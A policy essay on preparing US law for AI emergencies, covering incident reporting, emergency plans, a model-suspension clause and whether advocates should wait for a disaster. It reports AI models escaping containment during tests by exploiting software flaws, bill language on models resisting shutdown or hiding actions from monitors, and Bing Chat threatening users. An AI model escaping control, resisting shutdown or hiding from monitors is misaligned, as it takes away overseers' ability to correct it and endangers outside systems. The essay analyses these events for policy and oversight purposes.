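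Anthropic has given Congress a draft bill that sets numerical thresholds for government action against a model. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the government could act only if it foresaw imminent harm that would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Applying these thresholds would require forecasts, and experts could easily disagree about whether a model might hurt 40 people or 400.

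An observable event, such as a model copying its own weights to a computer outside the company, would make a better trigger. But a dangerous model might never do the particular thing the law describes. Companies may accept a trigger more readily than an immediate limit because it requires little of them until the event occurs. If they accept it because they think it will never apply, though, they will probably fight it when it does.

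### Incident reports and investigators

A government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a three-phase system for AI models that the public can use. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

The system begins before release, when the developer writes a "national security case". This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the model can't help an amateur attack the electricity grid. Any event that weakens a claim in the case then counts as an incident, even if nobody has been harmed. Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. A company's staff might struggle to judge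 that at short notice.

In the second phase, the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates the emergency response. In the third, the agency investigates, with access to the model and the relevant records. It can then require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, not only the one that had the incident.

Ortega illustrates this with an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity workers. The developer finds out, sees that the attack contradicts its claim that the model's safeguards are robust, and calls the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid operators. Investigators start work about three weeks later and discover how the attacker got past a filter. They use the method to create a new test that all developers must run before releasing a model. These are level 1 and 2 measures,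 since Ortega does not propose a power to withdraw the model.

Ortega justifies each part of the system by pointing to similar rules for nuclear power, aviation and biological research. These precedents show that the system is workable, but not how many accidents such rules prevent. The nuclear example also shows the value of a regulator that can act without a new law. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a research programme on fire safety and issued new rules in 1980.

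Reporting deadlines vary a great deal.

| Rule or proposal | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rules | Plant operator | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
| US rules on genetic engineering | Laboratory | 24 hours after an organism escapes |
| Ortega's proposal | AI developer | 24 hours after discovering an incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluator | 72 hours after completing an assessment |
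| AI Kill Switch Act | AI developer | 15 days after becoming aware of an incident |

A 24-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI went public two days after its staff first noticed something suspicious. The longer delay came before they noticed anything. Ortega does not say how developers should discover incidents, and the proposal does not cover a model that escapes during testing. A monitoring rule would have been more useful in that case than a reporting rule.

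### Emergency plans and rehearsals

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would handle three emergencies. In one, a company uses a model to speed up its own AI research about tenfold and loses control of it. In another, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months people find a cheap way to remove the safeguards that stopped it from helping to make biological weapons.

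Wasil and colleagues look for where a response could fail. Employees may see the danger first but not know whom to tell. A junior official who hears from them may not know where to send the warning, and a senior official may not understand why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. Even officials who understand may have no plan. Prevention is the only real option for the two emergencies involving stolen or published weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

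Proposed measures include regular interviews with researchers at the leading companies, a hotline with trained staff, and inspectors stationed inside the companies, as there are at nuclear plants. A dedicated office would write plans for particular emergencies, define the signs that should trigger each plan, and run drills. If a company were losing control of its research, the government would halt work on the model, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours.

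The events of 2026 make the interviews look like a good idea, because an OpenAI employee said similar incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. The 48-hour plan is less convincing because it assumes that the government can legally order a company to stop training a model. No existing law clearly gives it that power, and holding a drill would not create it.

Rehearsals also have a mixed record. In July 2004 federal and local officials practised their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and the government's response was poor. By contrast, aviation officials closed American airspace within about an hour of the first crash on 11 September 2001, although nobody had given such an order before. They had clear authority and a working system for passing on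 instructions, which may matter more than practising for the exact event.

### A clause for suspending a model

The Commerce Department had to adapt an export law when it took Anthropic's models offline in June. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu argues that this left officials with no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". His bill is a useful starting point for designing a better procedure. The right-hand column below shows a hypothetical revision of the bill.

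| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Outside testing, a model has escaped control, resisted shutdown, hidden its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A model has entered somebody else's computers without permission, in testing or in use, and its developer can't show that it has prevented a repeat; or a model poses an imminent risk of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
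| Decision-maker | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The same, with written reasons |
| Time limit | None | 14 days, after which only a judge can extend the order, for up to 60 days at a time |
| Appeal | The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days | The same, but the court must hold a hearing within seven days |
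| Expiry of the power | None | Five years, unless Congress renews it |

The trigger for the emergency power is the bill's weakest part. Lieu's office says that the bill addresses the problems caused by both the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic episode, but the emergency power might not have applied to either. The breach happened during a test, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". A government lawyer could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion still applied. In the Anthropic episode in June, nothing harmful had yet happened, and the secretary can act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". The revised trigger covers both situations, but it also lets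 officials act on a prediction.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before suspending a model. That protects companies better from arbitrary orders, but it could take too long if a model was attacking hospitals. The revised clause lets the secretary act at once and then makes the government prove its case. If it had been in force in June, the government would have had to give its evidence in writing on 12 June and convince a judge by 26 June, or let Anthropic restore both models.

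Under Lieu's bill, a request for reconsideration does not pause the order, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. An order with no end date could therefore keep a model offline for months based on one official's judgement. A firm hearing date would probably also make the bill easier for the industry's allies in Congress to support.

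The hardest choice is whether to include an expiry date. Civil liberties groups would want one, but the power could then lapse, as the assault weapons ban did. Congress could instead make the power permanent and require the department to publish each order and its reasons.

Penalties also need to be large enough to make companies comply. The bill would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed an order. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by October, according to Tech Times UK, or about $178 million a day. A company of that size could afford the fine for a while, though the bill would also let the attorney general take the company to court.

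### How preparation can go wrong

Drafters tend to plan for the event they expect. Ortega planned for misuse of released models, but the next major incident came from a test. A narrow draft may be easier to pass, but if a different kind of incident occurs, its supporters may have to rewrite it during the crisis, when they have the least time. Drafters could instead prepare separate parts, such as a reporting duty, a power to investigate and a power to suspend, and introduce whichever ones fit the incident. Writing down the reason for each provision would also help whoever has to amend it quickly.

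Companies also prepare legislation in advance. Anthropic's draft would create a power to suspend models, but it would also prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model under the same framework and would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports a power to block dangerous models and warns against heavy-handed regulation. In a separate framework, Anthropic argues that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a rigorous federal one. After an incident, legislators in a hurry might override state laws without first passing a rigorous federal law.

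A law can also fail to address the cause of the event that prompted it. In February 2009 a commuter aircraft operated by Colgan Air crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, and investigators found that the captain had reacted wrongly to a stall warning. Congress passed a law 18 months later, and aviation officials then raised the minimum experience for most new airline co-pilots to 1,500 hours, although both pilots on the Colgan flight had more than that. A law passed within weeks of an AI incident could fit its cause even less well. Preparing a proposal in advance reduces this risk only if the people drafting it have also considered what evidence would show that it was the wrong remedy.

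### Planning around harm

Some people object that it is wrong to build a political strategy around other people's suffering. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, as saying, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." Few advocates put it so bluntly, but anyone who expects to benefit from a disaster has a reason to exaggerate small incidents, or to oppose modest improvements that would make a disaster less likely. It is also somewhat undemocratic to hold back a drastic law until people are too frightened to examine it.

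The usual reply is that preparing for harm is different from hoping for it. The IAEA wrote guidelines on nuclear accidents in 1984 and 1985, before Chernobyl, but it did not want an accident. If advocates expect serious incidents anyway, refusing to prepare would not prevent any harm, and it would leave the response to whoever had prepared.

That reply works better for some kinds of preparation than others. Incident reporting, inspections and drills make disasters less likely or less harmful, so they are worthwhile even if no policy window opens. A draft law is easier to defend if its authors publish it early, let opponents criticise it and try to pass it immediately, as Lieu and Moran did. The objection still applies to advocates who hold back a useful measure because they expect to get a stricter one after people have been hurt.

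## Whether to count on an incident

Advocates who hold back a measure until after a disaster are betting that the disaster will come in time and that people will draw the right lesson from it. People who think advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether this is a good bet. The question also matters to opponents of strict controls, who may prefer a modest law now to whatever a frightened government would impose later.

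### The case that only a shock will work

A limit on frontier AI would burden companies and their customers immediately, while nobody would see the disaster it had prevented. A legislator therefore gets little credit for acting early. The essay *Warning Shots* uses Sputnik to argue that institutions respond to shocks more readily than to forecasts. Specialists already knew most of what the launch revealed, but politicians now saw its importance. By 1959 the US National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled.

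Some advocates saw the Hugging Face breach the same way. Four days after OpenAI's admission, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the breach had blown open the "Overton window", the range of policies that people can propose without seeming extreme. One reader replied that it was the first AI development their mother had heard of. Leong also warned that the opportunity might not last, just as the one after ChatGPT's launch had not.

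Governments have sometimes imposed strict limits without a fresh disaster. Germany capped its nuclear output in 2002, nine years before Fukushima, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 with no incident to prompt it. But neither measure limited what a country's own AI developers could train. A domestic cap on training may still need a shock, and no government has yet tested whether it does.

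### The case for steady persuasion

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that waiting for a disaster is callous, and that it is also ineffective because people interpret events using what they already believe. They give the example of an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. These campaigners think advocates should teach the public a general way of thinking about AI's dangers, since nobody can predict which incident will occur.

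A newsletter post also called *Warning shots* adds that politicians have a personal reason to act early. They could survive most past disasters and legislate afterwards, but an AI catastrophe might kill them too. The post's best example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. However, the example also supports the opposing view, because those governments first responded by building the weapons. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on terms.

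Some evidence suggests that public concern can build without a dramatic incident. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that only 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI, and that state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025. The breach can't explain those bills, but most of them had nothing to do with frontier training, so general dislike of AI doesn't necessarily lead to strict limits.

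Some sceptics may be hard to persuade by either route. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of forecasters who thought extreme risk from AI was very unlikely. Even after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused over $10 billion in damage, they would raise their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%. They may have assumed that society would react strongly enough to remove much of the remaining danger. But legislators don't need to believe AI could cause extinction to restrict it after it has killed 100,000 people.

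### Why a usable wake-up call may not come

Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people who rely on a future shock rarely examine what it would look like. Good safeguards might stop amateurs from misusing AI but not a determined group with more resources. The first serious attack could then be very large, without smaller attacks beforehand as a warning. Job losses could build up too slowly to cause sudden alarm, and near misses rarely make national headlines.

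Leicht also expects that AI's part in a cyberattack or pandemic may emerge only after the policy window has closed. Even if AI's part is recognized quickly, the incident could draw attention to the wrong problem. Developers work hardest to prevent the largest harms, so the first incident to reach the public might involve a less central risk, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. Experts on deepfakes would then lead the debate, and politicians would settle into positions that a later, more relevant incident might not change. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that France built in the 1930s and German forces bypassed in 1940.

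The Hugging Face breach is a partial counterexample. It concerned loss of control, one of the central worries about frontier AI, and people learned within days that AI was responsible. But OpenAI came forward voluntarily. If it had kept quiet, attribution might well have come late, as Leicht predicted. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the episode shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

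Companies could also blame an incident on the AI being too weak. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligent AI would give no warning before it defeated humanity, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping design a pathogen, for example, companies might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. OpenAI's request for federal safety requirements after the breach suggests that companies won't always respond this way, though it did not ask for a power to block models.

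### Whether early laws misfire

Acting before any serious harm has its own risks. Leicht's 2024 essay for Tech Policy Press uses the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the essay, the campaign left behind an organised opposition that would mobilise faster next time. Advocates also hurt their credibility by making AI-assisted pathogens sound more imminent than later evidence supported.

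Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on building government institutes to study and test AI, which attracted far less resistance. The American institute was renamed but survived the change of president in 2025, while Biden's executive order was revoked. But California passed a narrower law on frontier AI a year after the veto, and the failed bill may have contributed to the slow process Kingdon called softening, even though it also created enemies. Leicht concedes that the argument for waiting is weaker if AI's dangers could arrive suddenly, without clear warning.

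### Demanding proof as a policy choice

Waiting for proof of harm leaves the existing rules in place and lets companies decide what evidence the public sees, even though it may sound neutral. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The paper also describes how tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research to delay regulation.

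The paper distinguishes "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing evidence.

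The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection, and incident reports. By its count, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute, by February 2025. These measures are mostly at levels 1 and 2 on the stringency scale. The paper therefore makes a good case against waiting for a disaster before requiring disclosure and audits, but a much weaker case against waiting for one before capping training.

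Opponents might worry that these rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their reply is reasonable, but the opponents may be right that stricter rules would follow. Congress built the strict pathogen law of 2002 on the modest registration system of 1996.

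### The danger of overreaction

A government that hasn't prepared for a shock could go wrong in two ways, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). It might impose a crackdown because it has no narrower option, or find that it is too late to do anything useful. It can't recall an open-weight model or chips already sold abroad, and defences against a biological attack take much longer to build than software patches.

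Their example of overreach is the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring and summer of 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested requiring developers to prove that models were safe before release, as drug companies must with medicines. The June order then took Anthropic's models offline. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, says the order hurt people defending computer systems and angered Europeans. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a separate directive, issued three days after the voluntary testing order of 2 June, had required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

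Crackdowns may also discourage developers from disclosing dangers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a developer who found dangerous biological abilities in a new model might hesitate to tell a government that could respond with a ban. They also expect intelligence and military agencies to take over if civilian ones lack expertise, which would mean more secrecy and fewer chances to challenge decisions.

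The events of 2026 support only part of this argument, since officials soon lifted the June order and issued nothing comparable after the breach. A disaster with many deaths would put far more pressure on officials, and the surveillance powers of 2001 show how long emergency measures can last.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the disagreement. They apply after an incident has happened, so the first premise, that a serious incident comes early enough, affects only the number of incidents.

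| Step, given that the previous ones succeed | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The incident seizes attention and people blame AI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A binding law or order follows | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| It restricts frontier AI | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| It lasts | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All four | 4% | 12.6% |

Preparation more than triples the chance of success, but any one incident would still probably fail to produce a lasting limit. Over five independent incidents, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, where *p* is the chance of success each time. That is about 18% without preparation and 49% with it. On average, advocates would need about eight incidents for one success if they had prepared, and 25 if they had not.

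### When incidents affect one another

Real incidents are not independent. Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reported that a review of over 141,000 of its own test runs had found similar escapes, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The first incident had prompted the review, so all the incidents were part of one burst of attention.

Habituation would make later incidents less likely to capture attention. Suppose the chance falls from 0.5 for the first incident to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and finally 0.1. But accumulated concern would make legislators more willing to act. Suppose it raises the chance of a binding law by 0.05 with each incident. The table shows the chance that at least one of five incidents produces a lasting limit on frontier AI.

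| Assumption | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents | 18% | 49% |
| Habituation only | 11% | 33% |
| Accumulated concern only | 23% | 55% |
| Both | 13% | 36% |

Habituation has the stronger effect here because of the numbers chosen. Someone who thinks public concern is growing quickly could choose numbers that reverse the result.

Having several incidents is also less reassuring if they can all fail for the same reason. For example, a president who refuses to sign a law can block the response to every incident during a term. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such an obstacle rules out success for all five incidents, and that otherwise each has a 25.2% chance of success. The average chance per incident is still 12.6%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 49% to 38%.

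### The estimate that matters most

Because the four probabilities are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The most important estimate is therefore the one reasonable people could disagree about most, probably the chance of a binding law. The prepared chain would have a 2% chance of success if that estimate were 0.1 and a 17% chance if it were 0.8. The estimate for attention is uncertain too. Only one of the four incidents compared earlier, the Hugging Face breach, caused a lasting political reaction, so 0.5 may be too high.

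The record on binding law in 2026 was poor. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterms as essentially shut. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. This procedure lets a bill pass without a vote if no senator objects. Kennedy thought anything more ambitious "would be impossible" before the election. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked even this bill the same day (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

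One failure should not change a forecast very much, though. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a law is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, which averages to 25%. A failure is 1.5 times as likely if the chance is 10%, so after one failure the forecaster should put 60% probability on the lower figure and 40% on the higher one. The average falls only to 22%. After three failures it would be about 17%. And the breach is not yet a clear failure, because Congress could still pass a law in response.

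The midterm elections may matter more than the breach. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Such a law would be at level 3. Hashim reasons that Democrats would need only about four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and that Trump might change course after a heavy defeat. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues such as the cost of living.

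In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people to prepare for the period just after the midterms and to pass something before the presidential primaries. If a strict law does pass in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the breach contributed. A forecaster who credits the law entirely to the breach will overestimate the effect the next incident can have.

### Acting too early, too late or on the wrong target

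Governments can make mistakes of timing or of aim, and the costs look different to supporters and opponents of strict controls.

| Mistake | Cost to someone who favours strict controls | Cost to someone who opposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Lost credibility and a better-organised opposition | Lost products and research, with no proven danger to justify them |
| Too late | Harm that no law can reverse | An improvised crackdown with few safeguards |
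| Wrong target | A false sense of safety, and less interest in a better law | Lasting burdens that make nobody safer |

How someone weighs the risk of limiting AI too early against the risk of limiting it too late depends largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is. An early limit is justified if it prevents more expected harm than it causes. People can accept this rule and still reach opposite conclusions if their estimates of the harm prevented differ a thousandfold. They also need to consider which mistakes a government can correct. A legislature can repeal a cap on training, but it can't reverse the deaths from a catastrophe, or any deaths the cap may have caused by delaying AI that would have sped up medical research.

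Opponents of strict controls have their own reason to worry about acting too late. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that libertarians should help develop narrow, well-designed powers now, because they won't always win the argument during a security emergency. An opponent who thinks a serious incident is unlikely could still reasonably refuse to help, since a new power might be used even without an emergency. CEPA's *Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands* makes a related case against hasty laws after the breach, warning that extra scrutiny could delay models that defenders need.

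A prompt law can also address the wrong cause. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that a kill switch fits OpenAI's account of the breach better than the evidence. In OpenAI's account, its models were too capable to contain, but the company had lowered their safeguards for the test and failed to keep them off the internet. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, audits of how companies test models, and liability for harm to outsiders.

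Both explanations can be true. The containment was poor, but the models also found a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software and used it to get out. Better containment rules would help with the first problem but might not be enough for a more capable model. Klonick warns that whichever approach Congress chooses will be hard to replace, and compares it to the cookie notices that still appear across websites although few people think they work.
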